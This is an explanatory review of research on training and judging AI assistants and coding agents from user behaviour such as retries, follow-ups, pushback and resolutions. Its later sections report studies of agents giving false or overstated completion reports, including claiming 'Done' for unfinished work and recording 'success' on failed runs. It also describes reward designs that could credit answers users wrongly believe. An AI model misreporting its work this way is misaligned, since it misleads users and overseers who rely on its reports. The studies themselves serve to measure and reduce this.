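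The accounts of training are less consistent. In 2025 Fin announced that it would train its own models to find and rank help articles, and that these would learn from "every successful resolution". But Patel describes one such model whose training examples came from about two million customer questions, with a language model scoring the articles for relevance. The labels did not reflect whether the customer's problem was resolved. Reid later said that user feedback heavily shaped the training of the article-finding model, possibly referring to a newer version.

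For the models that write text, Reid said that Intercom built a "resolution model" to substitute for the signal from real users. It predicts whether an answer has resolved the customer's question. This prediction is one part of the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and shifts towards those that score well. Other parts of the reward cover matters such as the answer's length and its use of bullet points. The training takes place offline, so Fin does not learn directly from live customers. In March 2026 Intercom released Apex 1.0, its first in-house model for writing Fin's main answers. According to VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*, the company trained it with reinforcement learning based on real resolution outcomes. By the time Intercom published *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026), the model was handling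 nearly all of Fin's English chats and emails.

The danger depends on which examples the resolution model learned from. If they included assumed resolutions, the model may have learned to give high scores to any answer that customers tend to leave after, including a wrong one that they believe. Confirmed resolutions would be safer examples, and Intercom seems to give them more weight, since its main claim for Apex 2.0 is that it produces 8.6% more of them than its predecessor. But a customer who thanks Fin for a refund that never arrives also produces a confirmed resolution, and neither the reward nor the comparison of models would count it as a failure.

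To guard against false answers, Intercom separately tests new models on cases in which businesses reported that Fin had made something up. Intercom says Apex 2.0 makes things up 16.5% less often than Apex 1.0. A false promise of a refund can be added to these test cases only after somebody notices the missing money and traces the problem back to Fin.

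## Chat assistants: retries and follow-up messages

Intercom treats a customer's request for more help as a sign that the problem isn't solved. This is reasonable in customer service, because most customers arrive with one problem and want to leave. But people use general chat assistants such as ChatGPT to draft, compare and revise, so they may write again even if the first answer was good.

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The assistant writes one, and the tenant then does one of five things.

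| What the tenant does | If the letter was poor | If the letter was good |
|---|---|---|
| Presses "regenerate" | Wants a usable letter | Wants a second version to compare |
| Rewords the request | The assistant misunderstood it | The tenant has thought of a different approach |
| Asks what "statutory" means | The letter is unclear | The tenant wants to understand it before sending it |
| Writes that the boiler broke in March, not May | The assistant got the date wrong | The tenant gave the wrong date |
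| Asks for a shorter version to send as a text message | The letter is too long | The letter is worth reusing |

A log that counts only requests would show the same thing in all five cases, namely that the tenant asked again.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Excluding opening requests, 55% of the messages were new requests, 36% were further attempts with some feedback, 7% repeated the request without adding anything, and under 2% were praise. These categories don't separate the tenant's five acts cleanly, because a thorough rewording counts as a new request and an added detail counts as another attempt.

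### Chai's labels for replies and regenerated answers

Chai Research runs an app in which people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company turned users' behaviour into two main training labels. The first recorded whether the conversation continued. In its simplest form, a character's reply was labelled 1 if the user wrote back and 0 if not. For the second, a reply was labelled 0 if the user pressed the app's regenerate button and 1 otherwise.

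Chai trained a small language model to predict these labels and left the chatbot itself unchanged. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message (usually four), and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. Chai then tested three versions for 30 days on separate groups of new users. The table shows the changes relative to a chatbot without this selection step.

| What the model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users retained at day 30 |
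|---|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Predicting regeneration barely lengthened conversations, but it improved retention about twice as much as predicting replies did. Retries therefore seem to reflect dislikes that conversation length doesn't capture. Irvine and colleagues assume that every regenerated reply was unsatisfactory, but someone making up a story with a character may just want to see another turn in the plot.

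None of these measures shows whether a user completed a task. Chai wanted to entertain people and bring them back, so it had reason to treat a user's leaving as a loss. In the tenant's case, the first label would give the assistant a 0 for the best outcome, in which the tenant copies the letter and leaves, and mostly 1s if the tenant has to ask six times.

Intercom's assumed resolutions have the opposite bias. Slower answers raised Intercom's resolution rate, probably because impatient customers left. When Chai added one second to its response time, conversations became 3% shorter, which worsened Chai's result on its own measure.

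### Students who reported their own outcomes

Researchers can study how follow-up messages relate to task success by asking users about their conversations. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) did this in *MonitrLLM* with 26 college students who used ChatGPT over two weeks. Through a browser extension, the students submitted a link to a conversation, what they had wanted from it, how it had gone, and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. They sent 206 reports, 194 of which were usable. Two researchers read each conversation alongside the student's notes and counted it as a failure only if the notes or the rating indicated that the student had not achieved the goal.

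Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet 23.1% of the conversations failed. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4, and noted that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time, but nothing in the transcript marked the conversation as a failure.

Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% of single exchanges. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that a long conversation is a sign of difficulty rather than engagement. That fairly describes the difference between the two groups, but 70% of the conversations with follow-ups did not fail.

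The percentages imply about 36 failures among 120 conversations with follow-ups and 9 among 75 without. A company that labelled conversations with follow-ups as failures and the rest as successes would be right about 52% of the time. If it labelled every conversation a success, it would be right 77% of the time.

The meaning of a follow-up may also depend on the task. Students followed up equally often when they wanted help with writing and plans or advice (69.2%), but about seven of the 26 writing conversations failed, compared with three of the 26 planning or advice conversations. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, though one would be plausible, since people planning a trip may often add requests as they go along.

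The students also all attended one American university, and the researchers asked them to report conversations they considered worth reflecting on. The 23.1% therefore applies only to the reported conversations, not to ChatGPT in general or to everything these students did with it. The gap between 30% and 12% is probably too large to be chance, but it is less certain than it would be with 194 independent reports, because each student submitted several. The study gives reasonable evidence that follow-ups and failure tend to occur together and that high satisfaction can hide failures, but it can't show how strong the link between follow-ups and failure is among other users.

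Even these reports miss wrong answers that users believe. Ojewale and colleagues found that factual errors were the main problem in seven conversations, but they consider this a minimum because students could report only the errors they noticed.

### Why training on complaints gave mixed results

Public chat logs contain far more conversations than a student study can collect, but they rarely record outcomes. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for evidence of outcomes in users' follow-up messages. They used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the second of which comes from a website where people try out and compare models. They distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback, in which the user rewords the request, says the answer is wrong, says how to correct it, or asks for something it left out. They did not count a message as feedback if it only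 moved to the next task.

Two of the researchers labelled the same conversations and agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (Cohen's kappa of 0.70). GPT-4o-mini, which they used to label messages in bulk, was much less reliable. In conversations where the researchers had labelled every follow-up, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback.

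Praise was also a poor guide to quality. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. From each collection, they took 20,000 conversations labeled as containing negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini answer the original requests again. In one version they gave it the first answer and the user's complaint, and in the other they gave it only the request. For comparison, they also had it answer requests chosen at random. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on these new answers.

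They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. GPT-4 graded both tests. The table gives the scores after training on WildChat (higher is better).

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
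| New answers to requests that drew complaints, written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Much of the improvement, especially for Mistral, came from learning from a stronger model, so the right comparison is with training on the random requests. In that comparison, training on answers written with the complaint produced the best scores on the short questions in MT-Bench and the worst on the complex ones in WildBench. Training on the LMSYS conversations had the same effect on WildBench, but on MT-Bench the complaints helped only Vicuna.

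Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Learning from complaints may help only with easier tasks. Or WildBench requests may already say clearly what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. For example, if tenants often ask for a shorter letter, the model may start writing short letters even for someone who asked for a full page. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

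### Improvements that an LLM judge fails to recognise

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is useful but the usual tests fail to show it. They planted errors in a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions. In one example, they removed the word that limited a database instruction to deleting inactive accounts, so it would delete every account. Other models then tried to improve the flawed answers, with or without a simulated user's feedback.

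Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% when the feedback explained the correction. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the rate rose from about 49% to 81%. Feedback that said only that the answer was wrong raised the rate by 3.4 points for Gemini and 10.3 points for Qwen. A bare retry gives the model at most about that much information, so it may be a useful signal, but a much weaker one than a message that explains the fault.

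The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, after removing feedback that reflected only one user's wishes. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and later add that it should be vegan. A model judged that only 47.9% of the feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. A company that counted every feedback message as a failure would penalise many answers that had met the request as written.

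With the remaining feedback, Gemini's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked an LLM judge to choose between the two revisions. The judge, which saw the user's question but not the feedback, chose the corrected answer in only 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's. It was also worse at recognising corrections to errors that a similar model couldn't fix by itself. This could help explain the results of Liu and colleagues, who also relied on models to grade the answers.

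The evidence is strongest for the planted errors, because the researchers knew what was wrong and human checks agreed well with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had fixed it (kappa 0.81). For real conversations, kappa was only 0.24, so those success rates are much less certain. That test also checked whether the revision addressed the feedback, which gives an obvious advantage to a model that has read the feedback.

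Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revisions, so they haven't shown that training a model on complaints would improve its answers to new questions. Jin and colleagues did train a model, using feedback from simulated users who pointed out mistakes in mathematical solutions without correcting them. Its average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, the simulated users always pointed to real errors. When using feedback from real WildChat users, Jin and colleagues discarded any rewritten answer that another model scored below the original, and they found such filtering essential.

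### Training on the user's next message

Two systems from 2026 learn more directly from what happens after an answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use a model's own reaction to the follow-up message. After the user replies, the model rereads its earlier answer and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) if it had known what the user would say. The training signal for each token is

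A = log [ P(token | conversation and follow-up) / P(token | conversation) ]

Training makes the token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose a user asks for a one-word answer, gets a full sentence and complains. A token in the unwanted part of the sentence might have a probability of 0.6 before the complaint and 0.06 after it. A is then log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, so training makes that token less likely.

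The researchers trained several models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges answers to general requests, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9 to 85.0. When the training used randomly chosen conversations instead, the gains were smaller, and performance on difficult mathematics and coding questions fell slightly.

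The method gets no training signal from a conversation without a follow-up message, so Kleine Buening and colleagues left out about 6,000 such conversations. When users moved on to an unrelated subject, the signal was close to zero and occasionally slightly positive. If the assistant invents a law in the tenant's letter and the tenant believes it, training will therefore do little or nothing to discourage the invention.

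*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents, and combines it with a reward of 1, −1 or 0 for each step. An LLM judge chooses the reward after seeing the agent's output and what came next, which may be a user's message or the result of a command. The judge is instructed to give 1 if the user says thanks or moves on, −1 if the user asks for a retry, a correction or any other change, and 0 if the reply is ambiguous, such as an unrelated request. The agent could therefore lose a point when the tenant asks for a shorter version of a good letter, and gain one when a user believes a false completion report and moves on to the next step. Command errors also count against the agent, which should catch some false reports, but only if the failed action produced a visible error.

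The test of this system on personal assistants used simulated users with style preferences. A student wanted homework that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. When trained on all three together, the agent needed about 10 sessions on average before its first answers consistently met each user's preference. With the simple reward alone, it needed about 14. This shows that an agent can quickly learn a preference from follow-up messages, but the measure did not cover whether the homework or grading was correct.

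The simulated users also had instructions to declare the job done once the agent said it had saved the file, but no instructions to open the file and check.

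## Coding agents: what recorded sessions show about pushback and silent endings

Real developers often open the file, and they leave evidence of what they decided. Most keep their work in a repository, which stores every committed version of a project's files. If an agent writes 200 lines and the developer commits 50 of them, anyone with both the conversation and the repository can work out which 50. Baumann and colleagues collected both for SWE-chat. Its current version, from September 2026, covers almost 18,000 sessions by 589 users in more than 700 public projects.

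The developers had installed Entire.io's logging tool, which saves each session's transcript alongside the project and links it to a commit. To measure how much of the agent's code survived, the researchers replayed its edits in order, tagged every line it added, and looked for those lines in the version the developer committed.

Everyone in SWE-chat chose to log and publish their sessions, so the dataset mostly reflects early adopters who work publicly. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, and 16% come from Entire.io's own repository.

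### Why pushback is a poor label for a session

Baumann and colleagues used a language model to classify each prompt, given the conversation before it, as correcting the agent, rejecting its work, reporting a failure or carrying on. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, about half of all turns in total. Yet an LLM judge gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100, and when two people scored 100 sessions by hand, 88 scored at least 50.

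These results are compatible because pushback is measured per turn and success per session, and the average session has about 13 prompts. If each follow-up message had an independent 45.7% chance of being pushback, a session with five follow-ups would have a 95% chance of containing at least one instance. Pushback probably clusters in difficult sessions, which would make the true figure lower, but a rule that counted every session with pushback as a failure would still misclassify many that ended well.

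Some of this pushback isn't criticism. The model is instructed to count a change of mind as a correction, such as when a developer decides to skip the tests after all. It is also told to count a user supplying missing context, whereas the instructions in *SWE-WhatIf* exclude information the agent could not have had. The labels are also rough. On 100 test prompts, the model agreed with people 79% of the time about whether a prompt was pushback at all.

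Many developers routinely correct the agent as they work. The most common type of user in SWE-chat is what Baumann and colleagues call the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and asks for precise adjustments. Such a user might push back ten times and finish with exactly the program they wanted. Pushback also varies with the subject. It reached 74% of prompts about the visible parts of websites and apps, perhaps because anyone can see that a button is in the wrong place. A mistake in how a program stores dates might draw no comment for months, so a company that judged its agent by pushback could mistakenly conclude that the agent was worse at visible features than at storing data.

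Interruptions also need careful interpretation. Claude Code can present a plan before it edits anything. This step accounts for only 0.1% of its tool calls, but it was the last step before 14.7% of interruptions. These users apparently read the plan, disliked it and stopped the agent before it changed any code, which is an easy way to avoid a failure.

An interruption at the very end of a session looks worse. The researchers read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions and often found that the user had interrupted and left before the agent delivered anything useful. Whether the user stays to give new instructions therefore seems to matter more than the interruption itself. This evidence is partly circular, though, because the judge is instructed to weight the ending heavily.

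The judge is also instructed to mark down sessions in which the user had to keep correcting the agent, and to treat commits as a strong sign of success, so its scores are not an independent check on pushback. The scores are also imprecise for any single session. Agreement between the two people who scored sessions by hand was only 0.50, where 1 is perfect, and the judge's agreement with their final scores was 0.60.

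A better use for pushback is as a measure of effort. *SWE-WhatIf* replays recorded sessions with new agents and a simulated user, because a real user's recorded complaint may make no sense if the new agent never made the mistake. It scores each replay as

adjusted success = s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

Here s is the share of the user's goals that the new agent met, n_real is the number of messages the real user sent after the opening request, and n_sim is the number the simulated user sent. Suppose an agent meets 80% of the goals in a session where the real user sent seven messages after the opening request. If the simulated user sends only three, the score is 0.8 × 8/4 = 1.6. If it sends 15, the score is 0.8 × 8/16 = 0.4. Extra corrections lower the score without turning a success into a failure. Every other message from the simulated user also lowers the score, even a friendly request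 for the next feature, although the comparison with the real session partly offsets this.

### Sessions that never reached the log

If a developer throws away everything the agent wrote, there is nothing to commit, and the session log never reaches the public repository. SWE-chat therefore probably lacks many of the sessions in which a user gave up and left, which are the most important ones for studying silent failure.

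Baumann and colleagues calculate how much missing sessions could lower the mean score. If a is the share of all sessions that are missing, and each missing session scores zero, the true mean is (1 − a) × 73.2, where 73.2 is the mean of the recorded sessions.

Scoring the missing sessions as zero is harsh, since a developer may ask how a function works, get a good explanation and leave without committing anything. In web search, this would be called good abandonment. If the missing sessions have an average score of m, the formula becomes (1 − a) × 73.2 + a × m. The last column of the table uses an invented value of 50 for m.

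| Share of all sessions missing | Missing sessions, if 18,000 were recorded | Mean if each is worth 0 | Mean if they average 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 65.9 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 4,500 | 58.6 | 68.6 |
| 30% | about 7,700 | 51.2 | 66.2 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The three percentages are illustrations, and SWE-chat has no data for estimating the real one.

Missing sessions can also reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose agent A averages 73 in its recorded sessions and agent B averages 76, but 10% of A's sessions and 25% of B's were abandoned and never recorded. If the abandoned sessions score zero, A's true mean is about 66 and B's is 57, so B looks better in the records but is worse overall. A company that records every session on its own servers avoids this problem, but it still has to decide how to treat sessions that just stop.

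### How much of the agent's code developers keep

In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit, or 65.4% excluding lines the agents later replaced themselves. Most of the loss came from developers, who deleted about 30% of the agents' code before committing. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of these deletions by hand. In 92 of them, the code did not reappear in the commit in any form, so developers had mostly rejected it rather than moved or reworded it.

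In April, an earlier release of SWE-chat put the figure at 44.3%. The agents may have improved since then, but the number of sessions also more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of them fell from 85% to 69%. The figures from both releases are based on the sessions that the researchers could clearly match with a commit, which make up just under half of all sessions in the current version.

Developers kept more of the agent's code when they wrote almost none themselves. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where both contributed. Baumann and colleagues leave two explanations open: the agents may have come closer to what these users wanted, or the users may have checked the code less carefully.

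A security scan gives some support to the less flattering one. An automatic checker found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines after vibe coding, 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together, and 0.12 when people wrote all of it. Differences between the projects could explain part of the gap, and a third of the warnings concerned one rule about how projects refer to automation scripts on GitHub. Still, the scan shows that developers commit code with faults in it, which is a concern for anyone who uses code survival as a training label.

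### Complaints with no visible ending

SWE-chat's success scores describe whole sessions, but Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. Of these, 5,785 come from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. The rest are chat histories exported with SpecStory, mostly from agents built into code editors.

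Tang and colleagues define an episode as a breakdown that the developer visibly corrected or objected to. A language model proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass removed almost half because the conversation did not support them. In about 1,800 of those removed, the session had ended before the agent finished. The model had treated the unfinished work as a sign of trouble, but a session can stop for many reasons. Human reviewers checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and accepted 93%.

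In 90.67% of the episodes, roughly 14,600, the conversation never shows whether the problem was solved. Many probably were solved, since a developer who sees that the agent's fix works may move on to the next task without saying so. The logs don't justify treating silence as success, which would count all of these episodes as solved, or requiring confirmation, which would count them all as unsolved.

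Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91.49% ended when the agent fixed the problem after explicit pushback. In 5.52% the developer wrote that they had taken over, and the agent corrected itself in only 2.99%. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers watching closely. That may be right, but the 2.99% is a poor measure of how often agents correct themselves, because an error the agent catches before anyone objects is never counted as an episode. Pushback often came just before a success, so a label that turns negative at the first complaint and stays negative would get those cases wrong.

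The category closest to a false completion report is "inaccurate self-reporting", which appears in 22.58% of episodes. In these, the agent misstates the status of its work, typically by claiming success too early. In one episode, a developer asked the agent to check item by item that a feature was complete. The agent answered that all ten tasks were complete and that the feature worked end to end. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

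The share of episodes with inaccurate self-reporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026. But agents may not have misreported their work more often, because the total number of episodes per user message fell over the same period. A shift towards command-line sessions may also explain part of the rise, since self-reporting problems are more common there (26.66% of episodes) than in code editors (20.36%). When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

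The study would have found no episode if the developer in the IP address example had not tried the feature, or had noticed the missing column and added it by hand without telling the agent. Tang and colleagues deliberately exclude problems that users never voiced, because chat logs contain no reliable evidence of them. They expect some kinds of problem to go unreported more than others, since people tend to protest when an agent ignores an instruction but may fix a small bug themselves. The 22.58% is therefore a share of the problems that users complained about. Measuring how often agents misreport their work requires comparing their reports with the work itself, as several audits have done.

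A developer who ends a session quietly may return to the same problem later. When a session contained an episode, the next session in the same repository contained one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Some of these repeat episodes may be the same fault recurring in a new conversation, which would have a new session identifier in a log. Others probably reflect a difficult project or a demanding developer, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

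### How Factory and Anthropic label sessions

Companies that make coding agents have the same kinds of evidence, and they increasingly use language models to interpret it. Factory, which sells the coding agent Droid, describes in *Signals* (2026) a system that uses a language model to read thousands of sessions a day and record whether each one ended in success or abandonment. The model separately looks for signs of friction, such as three or more rephrasings in a row, requests to undo work, rejected tool calls and an increasingly irritated tone. It also records moments of delight, such as a user saying that the agent saved them hours.

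Keeping friction separate from the outcome avoids treating every complaint or error as a sign that the whole session failed. Factory gives the example of a session with 45 tool calls that finished its task in 12 minutes. It would count as a plain success in ordinary statistics, but the user spent three of those minutes rewording the same request five times, with growing frustration. Users also showed more delight in sessions where Droid hit an error and recovered than in sessions without errors.

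Factory found that a user who has rephrased a request three times has roughly a 40% chance of doing it again, and that sessions are much less likely to be completed after five rephrasings. This is plausible, but the same system labels both the rephrasing and the session's success, so a user's visible frustration may influence both labels. Factory publishes no comparison of these labels with the judgments of users or human reviewers.

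When a friction pattern becomes common enough, the system files a ticket, and Droid writes a fix for a person to approve. After one change to how Droid handles ambiguous requests, repeated rephrasing fell by 30% within two days. Droid may have understood people better, but rephrasing would also fall if more users gave up after their first attempt. Telling these apart requires the abandonment rate, which Factory does not report for that change.

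Signals also leaves out sessions in which the agent took fewer than 30 steps, to focus on meaningful interactions. That rule would probably exclude the web shop session, which had only a handful of steps, and sessions in which the user sees one bad answer and leaves.

Claude Code's /insights command gives developers a report on their own recent sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, the report covers what they work on, where they run into friction (such as misunderstood requests or buggy code), and how they could use the tool more effectively. One run analyses up to 200 new sessions stored on the developer's machine, and it too skips very short ones. Leaving those out is less of a problem here than in a company's success rate, because developers reading their own report can remember why they left.

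Managers have no such memory, but Anthropic offers them a separate service, still in beta. *Get started with smart reports* explains that Claude reads a sample of a team's transcripts, describes what each session produced, and counts the sessions that produced nothing usable, along with their cost. The guide does not explain how Claude decides what is usable. Like any judge that reads only transcripts, Claude could miss a broken fix that the developer accepted. Anthropic warns customers not to use the reports to evaluate individual employees.

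Some model developers go further and train on users' reactions. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) calls users the most faithful judges of an agent's work because they know what they wanted. The team turned feedback from coding sessions into training signals and improved its models on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. The argument is strongest for things a user can judge at a glance, like the position of a button. The developer with the missing database column knew what they wanted but could not tell that the agent had failed until they tried to use the feature.

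### Follow-ups caused by an unclear report

A user who writes back after an agent completes a task may have no complaint about the work. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can understand what an agent tells them when it finishes. Eight current models worked on research and business projects for a scripted client. A language model then read each of the 480 replies, seeing only what the client had seen, and checked whether the reply made sense and answered the request.

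Overall, 54% of the replies were judged unusable. Of the 258 unusable replies, 222 contained something the client could not interpret, and 73 did not answer the request (some had both problems). In one report on document search, the agent referred to a paper as "R07", a label from its search tool that the client had never seen. The problem was worst after long stretches of work. When the agent had gone through three or more rounds of tool calls, 70% of its replies were unusable.

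The exact percentages may not apply to developers, because these were not recorded coding sessions and the model that judged the replies agreed with the majority of human readers 82% of the time. But coding agents also invent names for files, tests and settings as they work, and a developer who has not followed every step could easily be just as confused.

Such a developer has to ask what the report means or search the agent's records, even if the work was good. Under the instructions behind SWE-chat, a simple question does not count as pushback, but a message like "I asked which version is faster, not which files you changed" probably would, even if the agent had found the answer and left it out.

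Jiang and colleagues reduced the share of unusable replies from 52% to 43% by telling the agent what its final message had to contain, and to 36% by having another model rewrite the message. Neither step changed the underlying work. If a company did the same, its users would have fewer reasons to ask what a report meant, so a success rate based on follow-ups could rise without the agent completing more tasks. Pushback could also increase, because a developer who understands the report is more likely to notice what is wrong with it.

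## False completion reports: how often they occur and who catches them

A user who believes a false report has no reason to write back, so researchers can measure how often false reports occur only by comparing what agents reported with a record of what the agents did.

Such a comparison can reveal a false claim about work the agent actually did. In the case of the missing database tables, the agent had added the code it described, and only its claim about the code's effect was false. It did not look at that code again until the user complained.

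### Over a third of sampled reports contained a false or unsupported claim

Yang and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat and took one work report from each session that had one. They removed those that were out of scope or unclear, which left 435 reports. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another checked the result. They called a claim "unfaithful" if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

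By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 contained exactly one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. The rate for individual claims is lower, at about one in five (484 of a set of 2,356, inferred from the researchers' figures).

An agent can complete a task and still make an unfaithful claim about it. In one session, an agent added four items to a list of six pending jobs and reported that the list had grown from 6 to 14. It had created and saved all four items, and only the total, which should have been 10, was wrong. In another session, an unfaithful claim concealed unfinished work. The agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and wrote "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, and the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed.

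The 37.24% is therefore neither a failure rate nor a rate of false completion reports, and Yang and colleagues do not say how many of the 162 reports concealed a failure. It may also understate unfaithful reporting, because claims that the records could neither confirm nor refute did not count against a report.

### What users challenged, and how long it took to put right

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers used a separate set of cases from the complaints that Tang and colleagues had collected. In each case, a user challenged something in the agent's report, and the agent then admitted the error or corrected it. The researchers could classify 339 claims from these cases.

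| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", although the pull request had not changed |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | 14 pending jobs instead of 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | A guess about why an audio player is silent, stated as fact |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 28 (8.3%) | A new version called "healthy" after a check of the old one |

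Some claims fit more than one category. Agents that overstated their success had often done real work first. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

The 339 claims are only those that a user noticed and the agent admitted, and a user is more likely to notice a plugin that hangs than a wrong explanation of why it hung. Multiplying 69.3% by 37.24% therefore does not show that about a quarter of all reports overstate success.

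Dealing with a challenged case took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes. A minority of long cases raised these averages, and the medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes. A tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times include only the agent's writing and tool use, not the user's reading, testing and typing. However, the follow-up often included finishing or repairing the work, which would have taken time even if the agent had admitted the problem from the start.

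The researchers also labeled more user messages as dissatisfied in these cases (40.28%) than in other sessions (17.90%). The share was still 30.71% after excluding the message in which the user first objected. Part of the difference may come from annoyance at software that did not work, since the comparison sessions were not chosen for having similar faults.

### Checking customer service agents against a database

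*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) offers a narrower measure, closer to the false completion reports discussed here. The study uses tau2-bench, a test in which a language model plays a customer and an agent handles requests such as flight changes, returns and phone problems. When the conversation ends, a program compares the simulated company's records with the state they should be in. If the agent says it has refunded $686 but the database contains no refund, the agent fails.

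Advani collected 9,876 of these conversations from a public leaderboard, of which 1,730 had failed, and sorted the failures by the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. A human reader checked 200 failures and agreed with the sorting on 91.5% of them.

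| Service | Conversations | Failures | Failures that claimed success | Honest failures | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Most conversations succeeded, so false claims of success make up about 10% of all airline and retail conversations and 0.4% of telecom ones.

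Unlike customers in the other tasks, the simulated telecom customer can check independently whether a repair worked. An agent that announces a repair too early may therefore hear that the problem is still there, while an airline customer has to rely on what the agent says about a refund. Advani treats this explanation for the 3% as a hypothesis. It is plausible, but it rests on 15 cases from a single kind of service, which may differ from the others in other ways.

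Across the three services, the share of failures that the agent reported as successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in its failed conversations that reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action must have worked instead of checks on whether it had. The eight models also included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most are about a year old, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the percentages may not apply to the agents companies use now.

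Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, a test in which agents handle email, shopping and payments by writing code. Some of these agents record either "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so their wording needs no interpretation. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict, the agent had recorded "success". The models, including GPT-4o, were much older, and the figure excludes runs that stopped without a verdict. It is mainly useful as evidence that agents report false success in formal verdicts as well as in polite closing messages.

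### Why LLM judges and human readers miss them

A company without such a database check might ask an LLM judge to read the transcripts. Advani used AUROC to measure how well this works. Suppose the judge sees one conversation in which the agent falsely claimed success and one in which it succeeded. AUROC is the probability that the judge rates the first as more likely to have failed. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

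Advani tried five judge models with several sets of instructions on 295 conversations, and none scored above 0.65. The best score, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's final message. With the message included and the same instructions, Sonnet scored 0.576. Some judges also received the test's description of the task, including the actions the agent was supposed to take, but they still scored below 0.65.

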